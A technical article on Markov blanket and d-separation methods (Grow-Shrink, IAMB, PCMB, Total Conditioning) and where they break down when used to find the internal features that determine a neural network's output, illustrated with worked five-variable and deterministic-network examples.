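# Markov blanket and d-separation methods for finding which internal features determine a neural network's output, and where they fail

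## Screening off, d-separation and a neural network as a causal graph

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables such that, once you know their values, the remaining variables give you no further information about it. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and statisticians have since used it to choose variables for prediction. Interpretability researchers face a similar selection problem. A language model computes many thousands of internal quantities, or features, when it predicts the next word of a text, and researchers want to find the few that contain all the information the rest could provide about the output.

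Geneticists ask the same question about genes. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, a study of the sets of genes that predict a trait, proves that a set predicts the trait as well as possible, with no superfluous genes, exactly when it is a Markov boundary of the trait, meaning a Markov blanket that stops being one if it loses any variable. *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality* states more generally that, under broad conditions, a Markov blanket solves the feature selection problem for its target. The question about the language model therefore has a precise answer in principle. Finding it from recorded activations (the values that the network's units take on given inputs) requires several assumptions that a neural network does not obviously meet.

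### Conditional independence and d-separation

Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define X and Y as conditionally independent given Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for all values x, y and z with P(z) > 0. Where the conditional probabilities exist, this is equivalent to P(x | y, z) = P(x | z), so someone who already knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. We write this as X ⟂ Y | Z and say that Z screens off X from Y, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Z can be a single variable, a set of variables, or the empty set, in which case X and Y are simply independent.

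A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables connected by arrows, where following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. X is then a parent of Y, and Y is a child of X. The descendants of X are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, because adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

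Two arrows can meet at a variable in a chain, a fork or a collider. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines illustrate the chain with chicken pox (exposure → infection → rash). Exposure predicts the rash, but once we know whether a child is infected, exposure tells us nothing more about the rash, so infection screens off exposure from rash. Their example of a fork is a mixed sample of lead and copper pennies, in which density predicts electrical conductivity because the metal determines both (density ← metal → conductivity). Among the copper pennies alone, the correlation disappears.

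Conditioning on a collider, by contrast, can make two independent causes dependent, because it fixes their common effect. In an electrical "and" gate, for example, current flows in the output line X₃ only if it flows in both input lines, X₁ and X₂. The graph is X₁ → X₃ ← X₂. Suppose a separate fair coin decides whether each input is on, so the inputs are independent. If the output is off, the chance that X₂ is on is one in three, since three of the four input combinations leave the output off and X₂ is on in only one of them. If X₁ is also known to be on, the chance drops to zero.

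The rule of d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional") extends these three patterns to graphs of any size. A path between two variables is a sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path passes through a variable in Z that is not a collider on that path;
- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

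Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them.

Pearl and colleagues work through a graph with five variables and the arrows 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 4 and 4 → 5. Two paths join 2 and 3, one through the fork at 1 and the other through the collider at 4. The set {1} blocks both, so it d-separates 2 from 3. The set {1, 5} does not, because 5 is a descendant of 4. Learning the value of 5 gives information about 4, which is enough to make 2 and 3 dependent. The paper also states theorems that every independence d-separation finds in a graph holds in every distribution that fits the graph, and that no better rule is possible, because any independence it does not find is absent from at least one such distribution.

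### The causal Markov condition and causal faithfulness

Nothing so far guarantees that real data match a causal graph. Two assumptions make the connection, one in each direction.

Under the causal Markov condition, as Spirtes and colleagues state it, each variable is independent, given its parents, of every variable that is neither its parent nor its descendant. For a DAG, this is equivalent to saying that if Z d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X ⟂ Y | Z in the data. Causal faithfulness is the converse, that if X ⟂ Y | Z in the data, then Z d-separates X from Y in the graph. Spirtes and colleagues credit Pearl (1988) with the definitions of d-separation and faithfulness.

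Constraint-based structure learning, which infers all or part of a causal graph from tests of conditional independence, needs both assumptions. A researcher who finds two variables independent and concludes that no arrow joins them is relying on faithfulness. That conclusion would be wrong if, for example, two routes of influence cancelled exactly. For linear models, Spirtes and colleagues prove that the parameter settings with such accidental independences have measure zero, so a random draw of parameters would almost never produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless treats faithfulness as a methodological preference for graphs that explain an independence over graphs that merely allow it, not as a law about causes. That seems right for neural networks too, because training selects weights for their effect on performance, and the argument about random draws therefore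 gives less reason to assume faithfulness than it does elsewhere.

Most of the ways the Markov condition can fail come from the choice of variables. An unrecorded common cause leaves its effects correlated whatever else the researcher conditions on. Overlapping definitions also create correlations. If X, Y and Z are independent, then U = X + Y and W = Y + Z are correlated although neither causes the other. Coarse measurement can also make the condition fail. Spirtes and colleagues discuss a pool shot in which the cue ball can send either or both of two balls into pockets. The two outcomes are independent given the cue ball's exact momentum, but not given only that some collision took place.

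### Markov blankets and Markov boundaries

A Markov blanket of a target T is any set of variables that screens off T from all the others. The set of all the other variables is always a Markov blanket, but a useless one because it leaves nothing out. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket with no smaller Markov blanket inside it. Usage varies in this literature. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) and *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026), which credits Pearl (1988) with the term, both reserve "Markov blanket" for the smallest screening set, but keeping two terms is more useful.

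In a causal graph, the parents of T, its children and its children's other parents together form a Markov blanket of T, because conditioning on them blocks every path from T to a variable outside the set.

If the path leaves T through a parent, conditioning on that parent blocks it, because the parent has an arrow into T and so cannot be a collider on the path. If the path leaves through a child and continues along an arrow out of the child, the child is not a collider either, and conditioning on it blocks the path. If the path instead leaves the child against an arrow, as in T → C ← S, then C is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path at C. But S is another parent of C, so it is also in the conditioning set. Conditioning on S blocks the path, because S has an arrow into C and so is not a collider.

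Under causal faithfulness, this blanket is the only boundary. No set d-separates two variables joined by an arrow, so every blanket of T must contain all of T's parents and children. Conditioning on a child opens a path between T and the child's other parents, so the blanket must contain those too. In the five-variable graph above, the boundary of 2 is {1, 3, 4}. Variable 3 belongs in it because it helps to explain 4, even though it is neither a cause nor an effect of 2. A high value of 4 is weaker evidence about 2 if 3 already accounts for that value.

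Without faithfulness, the graph still supplies a blanket, but that blanket may be larger than necessary, and there may be several boundaries. *Molecular Signature Multiplicity* cites the intersection property as a sufficient condition for a single boundary, and Pearl and colleagues note that this property holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability. In a network whose units are exact functions of one another, most combinations are impossible, which is why many different sets can screen off the output.

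### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model has an equation that computes each variable's value from its parents, except for exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. Spirtes and colleagues chose logic circuits as their first examples because almost everyone who sees the circuit diagram can agree on what causes what.

A trained neural network is a very large circuit of this sort. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest common design, layer l computes its activations as a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), where σ is a nonlinear function and training has fixed the weights W and biases b. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) treats the architecture as the DAG, the inputs as the exogenous variables, and the weights, biases and nonlinearity together as the equations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024),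 a survey of causal methods in interpretability, extends this reading to any network. The network's computation graph is the full causal graph, and every component is a potential mediator, an internal variable through which the input affects the output.

These equations contain no noise. Each input fixes the value of every activation, so the only randomness is in which input comes up. (Language models often pick the next word at random, but only after the network has computed a probability for each word, and those probabilities are a fixed function of the text.) The complete wiring therefore satisfies the Markov condition if we treat the whole input as a single variable at the top of the graph. We can't treat each word as a separate exogenous variable because the standard theorem assumes that exogenous variables are independent of each other, and the words of a sentence are not.

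When researchers know a network's wiring, weights and every activation, it is unclear what a discovery method could add. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, concede that the low-level causal facts about a deep network are, in an obvious sense, already available, but they object that these facts give a human reader no understanding. The output's Markov blanket is an example. The output has no children, so its blanket in the full graph is just its parents, the units that feed the final calculation. This blanket is correct, but researchers can read it off the wiring without a discovery algorithm.

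Asking which units can influence which also helps little. Bleher observes that intervening on a neuron shows a link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. Spirtes and colleagues had met the same problem with causes in general. A dictator could make the price of tea in China affect the number of births in Chicago, so in practice people judge causes within a restricted range of circumstances.

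For a network, the restriction is a set of inputs and a behaviour, such as the choice between "he" and "she" on sentences of a certain type. The features that matter can change a lot with the inputs while the weights stay the same. Bleher trained a tiny network, with two inputs and three layers of four units, to sort points of the plane into quadrants, then mapped which groups of neurons, when suppressed together, shifted the activation of another neuron. For inputs from the four quadrants, the maps had 24, 220, 132 and 38 elements (single neurons and ordered groups). Untrained networks with random weights produced maps of comparable size, so the amount of structure on a map is not evidence that the network learned it.

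### Candidate features in a language model

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron and a set of attention heads. At each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and brings in information from those tokens according to the weights. Heads and perceptrons pass information to each other through the residual stream, which is a vector at each token position. Every component adds its output to this vector, and later components read from it.

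In a standard transformer, the residual stream after any layer, taken at all positions, determines the output, so it is a Markov blanket of the output. But it contains thousands of numbers at each position, which is far too many to serve as an explanation. The practical task is to break it into meaningful parts and find the few that determine the output on the inputs of interest.

Single neurons are the obvious parts, but Mueller and colleagues report many cases in which a concept that humans recognise corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a weighted combination of many neurons. Sparse autoencoders look for such directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as

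h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + ε,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions, often many thousands of them, and the f's say how strongly each direction is present. These are the SAE latents. On any one input nearly all of the f's are zero. The leftover ε is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the latents miss.

The latents and the error both cause problems that are predictable from the known failures of the Markov condition. The SAE computes all its latents from the same vector, so two latents in one layer can be strongly correlated although neither affects the other, as with U and W, which share a term. The error is a worse problem because the real network passes it on to later layers and it depends on the same input as the latents. A search over only the latents therefore omits a cause of the output that is correlated with the candidates. It may select a latent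 that has no influence of its own because that latent happens to predict the error.

### Observing a variable and setting it

A Markov blanket is defined by what someone could infer about the target from observing other variables, which is different from what would happen if someone set those variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. If the igniter is pressed and the flame is low, a cook can infer that the gas is low. But if the cook forces the flame to be low by some outside means while the knob is on high, the gas level stays high. The intervention replaces the flame's normal equation with a fixed value and removes the arrows that point into it, so the change affects only what depends on the flame, in this case the meat. Pearl writes the probability of Y as P(Y | X = x) when X is observed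 to be x, and as P(Y | do(X = x)) when X is set to x.

A clean intervention is expensive or infeasible in medicine or economics, but in a neural network a few lines of code can overwrite an activation, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure or manipulate as precisely.

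The methods differ mainly in the value they put in. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching inserts the value that the component took on another input, for example a sentence with a different name in it. Mueller and colleagues describe both with one formula. If m is some measure of the output and the mediator z normally has the value z₁ on input x, then the indirect effect of changing it to z₂ is

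m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Bleher objects to setting z₂ to zero because this can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and a damaged output may then reflect that unusual state more than the neuron's role.

A feature's membership in a Markov boundary may not match its effect under intervention. If the target is a unit in the middle of the network, its boundary normally includes its children, and setting a child does nothing to the target. Even when the target is the output, a latent can enter the boundary as a stand-in for an unrecorded cause such as the reconstruction error. Conversely, a unit that has the same value on every input in the dataset is independent of everything, so it belongs to no boundary, yet setting it to zero may badly degrade the output. A blanket search over recorded activations finds features that vary with the behaviour but can miss features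 the behaviour depends on, and intervention is the direct way to check for those.

### Causal faithfulness and circuit faithfulness

Interpretability researchers also use the word "faithful", but in a different sense. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It is commonly measured by ablating everything outside the circuit and seeing how much of the behaviour survives. Geiger and colleagues use the word in a related sense when they describe the field's goal as intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model, and they treat this faithfulness as a matter of degree.

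Causal faithfulness is an assumption about a graph and a probability distribution, and it fails if the distribution has even one independence that the graph does not imply. Causal faithfulness and circuit faithfulness do not guarantee each other. If the proposed circuit is the entire network, its circuit faithfulness is perfect, no matter how many accidental independences there are among the activations. A researcher can also propose the wrong components in a system with no accidental independences, and the circuit will then fail to reproduce the behaviour.

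## Grow-Shrink and IAMB on a five-variable example

A researcher can find the Markov boundary of one variable without first working out the whole causal graph. *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods* (Margaritis and Thrun, 1999) introduced Grow-Shrink, an algorithm that finds this boundary through a series of conditional independence tests. *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov, 2003) introduced IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), which keeps Grow-Shrink's two phases but chooses the next variable to add differently.

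### The two algorithms

Grow-Shrink keeps a working set S, which starts out empty. For a target T, the steps are:

1. Find any variable outside S that is dependent on T given S, and add it to S.
2. Repeat step 1 until every variable outside S is independent of T given S.
3. Find any variable in S that is independent of T given the rest of S, and remove it.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is nothing left to remove, and return S.

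Steps 1 and 2 are the growing phase. They can add a variable outside the Markov blanket, because a distant cause of T is dependent on T until the variables between them enter S. The shrinking phase, steps 3 and 4, removes such variables. An algorithm could skip the growing phase and shrink from the full set of variables, but its first tests would be weak because they would condition on all the other variables at once.

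Step 2 repeats because of spouses, the other parents of T's children. A spouse may become dependent on T only once S contains their shared child, a collider, so the algorithm must recheck variables it has already rejected.

Margaritis and Thrun leave the order of testing open, but suggest sorting the variables by their association with T. In the version that Tsamardinos and colleagues describe, Grow-Shrink sorts them once, while S is still empty. Spouses then tend to come last, and by that time S may contain many unnecessary variables. IAMB instead updates the ranking after every addition:

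1. For each variable outside S, measure the strength of its association with T given S.
2. Test the variable with the strongest association. If it is dependent on T given S, add it to S and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop adding. Remove from S, one at a time, each variable that is independent of T given the rest of S.

Tsamardinos and colleagues measure association by conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another when S is already known. For Gaussian variables, the absolute value of the partial correlation gives the same ranking.

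### The trace

Suppose that T and five other variables follow these equations, where each ε is an independent Gaussian noise term with variance 1:

- A = ε₁
- B = A + ε₂
- C = ε₃
- T = B + C + ε₄
- E = ε₅
- D = T + E + ε₆

The graph is A → B → T ← C, with T → D ← E. The boundary of T consists of its parents B and C, its child D, and its spouse E. A causes T only through B.

T is the sum of four noise terms, so its variance is 4. The variance of D is 6. The correlations with T are 0.50 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.50 for C, 0.82 for D and 0 for E.

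The later steps need partial correlations. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, define the partial correlation of two variables given Z as the correlation between what remains of each after a linear regression on Z. When Z is a single variable, such as D, there is a short formula:

ρ(T, E | D) = [ρ(T, E) − ρ(T, D) · ρ(E, D)] / √[(1 − ρ(T, D)²)(1 − ρ(E, D)²)]

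The correlation of D and E is 0.408, so the partial correlation of T and E given D is (0 − 0.816 × 0.408) / √(0.333 × 0.833) = −0.63. E is dependent on T given D because D is a collider.

With unlimited data, Grow-Shrink in alphabetical order runs as follows.

| Phase | Variable tested | Given | Partial correlation with T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | A | nothing | 0.50 | add |
| Grow | B | A | 0.58 | add |
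| Grow | C | A, B | 0.71 | add |
| Grow | D | A, B, C | 0.58 | add |
| Grow | E | A, B, C, D | −0.50 | add |
| Shrink | A | B, C, D, E | 0 | remove |
| Shrink | B | C, D, E | 0.58 | keep |
| Shrink | C | B, D, E | 0.50 | keep |
| Shrink | D | B, C, E | 0.71 | keep |
| Shrink | E | B, C, D | −0.50 | keep |

A enters S because B is not yet in it, and leaves after B enters and screens A off from the target. E passes its test only because D is already in S. If Grow-Shrink tested the variables in reverse alphabetical order, it would reject E on the first pass and add it on the second.

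IAMB recalculates every remaining partial correlation in each round and picks the largest in absolute value.

| S so far | A | B | C | D | E | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0 | D |
| D | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | | −0.63 | E |
| D, E | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 | | | B |
| D, E, B | 0 | | 0.50 | | | C |
| D, E, B, C | 0 | | | | | none |

E moves from last place to first once D is in S. A never enters S, and the removal step keeps all four members.

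Both algorithms return {B, C, D, E}. Grow-Shrink takes 10 tests and IAMB takes 19, if each association counts as a test. Grow-Shrink adds A and later removes it because it considers the variables in alphabetical order. If it sorted them by their initial correlation with T, it would reach B before A and reject A.

The advantage of IAMB's ranking depends on the number of spouses. Tsamardinos and colleagues generated random networks of 50, 200 and 1,000 variables and scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. When the boundary had one spouse, IAMB averaged 92.3 and Grow-Shrink 86.6, but ranking the variables by their association with T scored higher than both, at 96.1. With four spouses, IAMB scored 86.7, Grow-Shrink 74.2 and ranking by association 73.7.

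A network's output has no children and therefore no spouses, so IAMB may have less of an advantage for that target than in these experiments. Its advantage would matter more for a target in the middle of the network. Simple ranking, however, cannot separate a cause from a redundant variable correlated with it.

### What the correctness proofs assume

Tsamardinos and colleagues prove that IAMB returns the boundary if the distribution is faithful to a graph and the tests are reliable. They wrongly state in their proof sketch that every member of the boundary is dependent on T whatever else is known, which is false for spouses such as E. The proof is easy to repair because parents and children do have this property, so they always enter S. Once the children are in, the spouses become dependent on T and enter too. Any other variable is independent of T given the boundary or any larger set containing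 it, so the removal step removes it.

Margaritis and Thrun assumed only that the Markov boundary exists and is unique, but Tsamardinos and colleagues object that Grow-Shrink needs a stronger assumption. If T is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, the two coins are its unique boundary, but T is independent of each coin alone. Grow-Shrink therefore adds neither coin and returns an empty set. Later work modified the algorithm to test variables in groups.

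The algorithms do not need full causal faithfulness. Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006) prove in *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries* that IAMB is correct under the weaker composition property, which says that if T ⟂ X | Z and T ⟂ Y | Z, then T ⟂ {X, Y} | Z. Variables that are individually uninformative about T given Z must also be uninformative together.

This is enough because the growing phase stops when each variable outside S is independent of T given S. By composition, the outside variables taken together are then also independent of T given S, so S is a Markov blanket. Removing a variable that is independent of T given the rest of S always leaves a blanket, and when no such variable remains, the blanket is a Markov boundary. The argument doesn't depend on the order of additions, so it also covers Grow-Shrink.

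Every Gaussian distribution has the composition property, whether or not it is faithful to a graph. Peña and colleagues also note that if a system with hidden variables is faithful to a graph, the recorded variables still satisfy composition. IAMB then returns a boundary among the recorded variables, but its members need not be parents, children or spouses of T. If B is hidden in the example, the partial correlation of A and T given C, D and E is 0.33, so A replaces B in the boundary. An SAE latent can replace the reconstruction error in the same way.

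A variable can have more than one Markov boundary even when composition holds. If T, X and Y are always equal, {X} and {Y} are both boundaries of T, and IAMB returns one of them. Exact dependences are common in neural networks, although Margaritis and Thrun call equalities like this one pathological.

The proofs also require independent samples from one distribution and tests that are always correct. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* calls correct test decisions arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. One wrong decision can lead to others. For example, if a test misses D, E never becomes dependent on T, so the algorithm misses both.

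### The Fisher z test

In a finite sample, a partial correlation is almost never exactly zero, even when the variables are conditionally independent. The Fisher z test is the usual way to decide whether it is far enough from zero to count. It converts the sample partial correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and calculates √(n − |Z| − 3) · |z|, where n is the number of samples and |Z| is the number of conditioning variables. If the data are Gaussian and the two variables are conditionally independent, the result exceeds 1.96 about 5% of the time, so a researcher who accepts that error rate treats any larger value as evidence of dependence.

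In the test of E given A, B, C and D, r is −0.50. With 100 samples, the statistic is √93 × 0.549 = 5.3, well above the threshold. With 90 conditioning variables and the same r, it would be √7 × 0.549 = 1.5, and the algorithm would exclude E. With 97, the number under the root is zero, so the test cannot detect any dependence.

Conditioning can also shrink the partial correlation itself. B's correlation with T falls from 0.71 to 0.41 given D and E, because D already provides much of the information B carries about T. Detecting the smaller value takes about four times as many samples. Latents that overlap heavily would reduce one another's partial correlations in the same way.

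The test's Gaussian assumption is doubtful for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs. Two variables can be conditionally independent and still have a nonzero partial correlation, because linear regression does not remove a nonlinear influence. More data does not help. With a million samples, a partial correlation of 0.002 is significant, so even a slight nonlinearity could keep a redundant latent in S.

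A researcher could instead record only whether each latent is on or off, and compare counts. The usual tests for such data are the χ² and G² tests, which divide the samples into one group for each combination of the conditioning variables' values. Peña and colleagues use this setting to show how much data IAMB can need. IAMB skips a test unless there are at least five samples per degree of freedom, and with on-off variables the degrees of freedom double with each added conditioning variable.

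The test that adds the last member to a boundary of size k conditions on at least the other k − 1 members, so the rule requires 5 × 2ᵏ⁻¹ samples. That is 640 samples for a boundary of 8 variables and about 2.6 million for one of 20. For continuous data, the Fisher z test avoids this exponential growth, but it assumes a Gaussian distribution.

Kernel and nearest-neighbour tests are more flexible. Kernel tests can detect many kinds of nonlinear dependence, but their running time typically grows with the cube of the sample size. Nearest-neighbour tests estimate conditional mutual information directly, but become less precise as the conditioning set grows. The survey of independence tests cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that a test which controls false alarms for every continuous distribution has no power to detect any dependence, so a useful test must assume something about the data.

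### How the tests multiply

Grow-Shrink needs a number of tests roughly proportional to the number of variables, if a few passes are enough. IAMB recalculates every association after each addition, so the number of calculations is roughly the number of variables times the number of additions. For 10,000 latents and a boundary of 50, that is about half a million calculations. This is easy to compute if each calculation is a partial correlation, but the errors accumulate.

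Suppose all 10,000 latents are irrelevant and their test statistics are independent. At the 5% level, about 500 will look dependent on the target by chance. IAMB's ranking makes this worse because it picks the most extreme result each time. The largest of 10,000 such statistics is typically about 4, far above the 5% cutoff of 1.96, so IAMB would add one irrelevant latent after another.

A stricter threshold reduces these false additions but requires a larger sample. Pellet and Elisseeff suggest making the significance level inversely proportional to the number of tests. For 10,000 tests and an overall level of 5%, this gives a threshold of about 4.6 for the test statistic. A partial correlation of 0.1 then needs about 2,070 samples beyond the size of the conditioning set to reach the threshold, compared with 380 for a single test. Knockoff variables can also control false discoveries. They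 are artificial copies of the candidates, used to estimate how often chance alone produces a selection.

Samples of this size are easy to collect from a language model by running it on more text. The algorithms therefore have more samples to work with than in genetics, where there are often thousands of variables and only a few hundred samples. But the calculations above assume independent samples, and neighbouring words in one text are not independent.

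### Algorithms with smaller conditioning sets

HITON, from Aliferis, Tsamardinos and Statnikov, splits the search in two to avoid conditioning on the whole boundary. It first looks for the parents and children of T, discarding a candidate if it is independent of T given some subset of the other candidates. It then looks for spouses among the parents and children of those variables. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues later developed a general framework for such local searches in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* (2010).

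Peña and colleagues found an error in HITON's correctness proof. Suppose that T → Q → S and that R is a parent of both Q and S. Conditioning on Q blocks the path T → Q → S but opens the path T → Q ← R → S, so S still depends on T. Separating S from T requires conditioning on both Q and R, but R is neither a parent nor a child of T and is not among the candidates. HITON can therefore wrongly classify S as a child of T.

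Their own algorithm, PCMB (parents and children based Markov boundary), adds a check that accepts S as a neighbour of T only if a search starting from S also finds T. Here that search has both Q and R available, so it rejects T. PCMB is correct under causal faithfulness, and when the graph is a tree it never needs to condition on more than one variable. The five-variable example is a tree. B alone screens off A from T, and E can be identified as a spouse because it is independent of T until the test conditions on D.

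PCMB can need far fewer samples than IAMB. In a simulated network of 441 variables, one variable had a Markov boundary of 68 others. PCMB recovered all 68 from 500 samples, whereas IAMB found about 4% of them. Even if every variable had only two values, IAMB would need more than 10²⁰ samples to find the rest under the rule of five samples per degree of freedom.

However, PCMB depends more heavily on faithfulness, because its separate searches may give inconsistent results when faithfulness fails. Peña and colleagues therefore also proposed KIAMB, which assumes only composition. At each step, KIAMB draws a random subset of the variables that are dependent on T given S, and adds the one with the strongest dependence. Repeated runs can find different boundaries, or reach the same boundary by adding variables in an order that needs less data.

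"Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries" compares IAMB, PCMB and KIAMB on a drug-design task, predicting which chemical compounds bind to thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting. The data have 139,351 yes-or-no features but only 1,909 compounds to learn from. A simple classifier scored 54% on new compounds with IAMB's features and 63% with PCMB's, where chance is 50%. KIAMB returned 85 different feature sets in 114 runs. Twelve of those runs scored 69%, slightly above the 68% of the classifier that had won a public competition on these data, but 17 did worse than any run of IAMB.

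This experiment is the closest in scale to a search over SAE latents, and it is a reason not to treat a single run's output as the definitive list of features. Peña and colleagues recommend validating each set before accepting it, for instance on held-out data.

Total Conditioning, from Pellet and Elisseeff, takes the opposite approach to HITON and PCMB. It regresses T on all the other variables at once and keeps those with significant coefficients. In the example, the best linear prediction of T is

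0.5B + 0.5C + 0.5D − 0.5E,

and A has a coefficient of zero, so one regression gives the boundary. For Gaussian data the method is correct in large samples under causal faithfulness, if there are no hidden common causes.

The regression has no unique solution when there are fewer samples than variables, or when one variable is an exact linear combination of others. The second problem arises easily in a transformer, because the residual stream is the sum of component outputs, so including the stream and all of those outputs as variables creates an exact dependence. Strong correlations short of exact dependence still make individual coefficients hard to estimate.

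### Learned scores and limits on the number of tests

Some recent methods replace the separate tests with a neural network that learns the dependencies in the data. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (Nguyen, Duong and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate, for any target T and any set S, the conditional entropy H(T | S), which is the uncertainty about T that remains when S is known. Under causal faithfulness, the boundary is the smallest set that minimizes this entropy.

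Entropy has an exact formula for Gaussian variables, so the example can show exact values of such a score. As D, E, B and C enter S in IAMB's order, the entropy of T given S falls from 2.11 nats to 1.56, 1.31, 1.22 and 1.07. Adding A leaves it at 1.07. Adding B lowers it by only 0.09, so the network's estimates would have to be quite accurate to distinguish a real member of the blanket from a variable that adds nothing.

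This approach can handle nonlinear relationships without a separate model for every conditioning set. Nguyen and colleagues' score removes the Gaussian assumption, but they still assume independent samples and causal faithfulness. *Zero-Flow Encoders (2026)* proposes a related selector that lets the user choose the target after training. That could suit interpretability, where a researcher may want to study many outputs of one model.

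Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, study how many tests it takes to recover a whole causal graph, as far as independences can determine it. Let s be the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair is joined by an arrow whose direction the independences don't determine. They prove that any method based only on conditional independence tests needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 of them, even with unlimited data. For s = 20, that is more than a million. Their algorithm comes close to this limit, using at most the number of variables raised to a power proportional to s.

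The bound does not apply to a search for one boundary, which is a good reason to look for the boundary directly. The theorem also doesn't account for the layers of a neural network, which supply most of the causal order of the variables. Franquesa Monés and colleagues point out that if the full order is already known, one test per pair is enough to find every arrow. But each test conditions on all the variables that come before the later member of the pair, so the conditioning sets would be very large in a large network. When the later variable is the output, this amounts to Total Conditioning.

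### Runs on neural activations

A literature search found no published study that ran Grow-Shrink, IAMB or the successors described here on a neural network's activations. The evidence for their performance comes from simulated networks and from fields such as drug design, so any claim about what they would find in a language model is a prediction.

The nearest published work is *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They applied J-PCMCI+, a constraint-based method for time series, to twelve features in each of twelve language models. They trained a modified SAE on labelled sentences to detect these features, which corresponded to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt or grandiosity.

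Each model answered the same 30 questions at each of 50 steps. For each question, it saw only its answers to the other 29 from the previous step. The researchers raised one feature's activation during the first 25 steps, then stopped and recorded whether the other features stayed active. J-PCMCI+ used the recorded activations to infer which features at one step influenced which features at the next. Most of the links it found were within the depression group or within the mania group, with far fewer between the two groups.

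This shows that researchers can run conditional independence tests on features from a real language model, but Lee and colleagues had a much easier selection problem. They chose their twelve features in advance, whereas a Markov boundary search would have to pick a few from thousands. Their links also describe how one set of answers affects the next when the model reads its own text, not how features determine the output within a single pass through the network.

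## A deterministic network, where many different sets screen off the output

Every equation in the five-variable example included a noise term. A trained network has none, and even a very small one shows how much this changes a Markov blanket search. Let the input x be a random number, and let the network compute

- h₁ = 2x
- h₂ = ReLU(h₁)
- y = h₂

where ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The graph is x → h₁ → h₂ → y, so h₂ is the only parent of the output y.

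### One output with three Markov boundaries

Because h₂ is the parent of y, it screens y off from x and h₁. But x and h₁ each determine y too, so once either is known, the other variables give no further information about y. The sets {x}, {h₁} and {h₂} are therefore all Markov blankets of y. Each is also a Markov boundary, because its only proper subset is the empty set, which is not a blanket since y varies with the input.

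Grow-Shrink returns whichever of x, h₁ and h₂ it tests first. If it starts with h₁, it adds h₁ because y depends on it. Given h₁, y is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so neither x nor h₂ is added. The shrinking phase keeps h₁ because y depends on it when there are no other variables in the set. The algorithm returns {h₁}, which is a correct Markov boundary even though the network doesn't compute y directly from h₁.

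IAMB's ranking doesn't separate the three variables if it uses mutual information. Suppose x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Then y is 0 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Knowing any one of the three variables removes all of that uncertainty, so they tie. The entropy score of Nguyen and colleagues also produces a tie, since it is guaranteed to single out one set only under causal faithfulness.

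Faithfulness fails because y ⟂ h₂ | h₁ holds even though an arrow joins h₂ to y. No other graph can match the data exactly either, because d-separation always has the intersection property: if y ⟂ x | h₁ and y ⟂ h₁ | x, then y is independent of x and h₁ together. Here both premises are true and the conclusion is false. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the same argument for a list of numbers and its mean, with a target equal to the mean plus noise. The list and the mean each screen off the target from the other. The argument holds despite the noise in the target because the mean is an exact function of the list.

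A boundary need not lie on a path to the output. If we add a unit g = 3x with no outgoing connections, we can compute x, and therefore y, from its value, so {g} is a fourth boundary. But setting g to any value leaves y unchanged.

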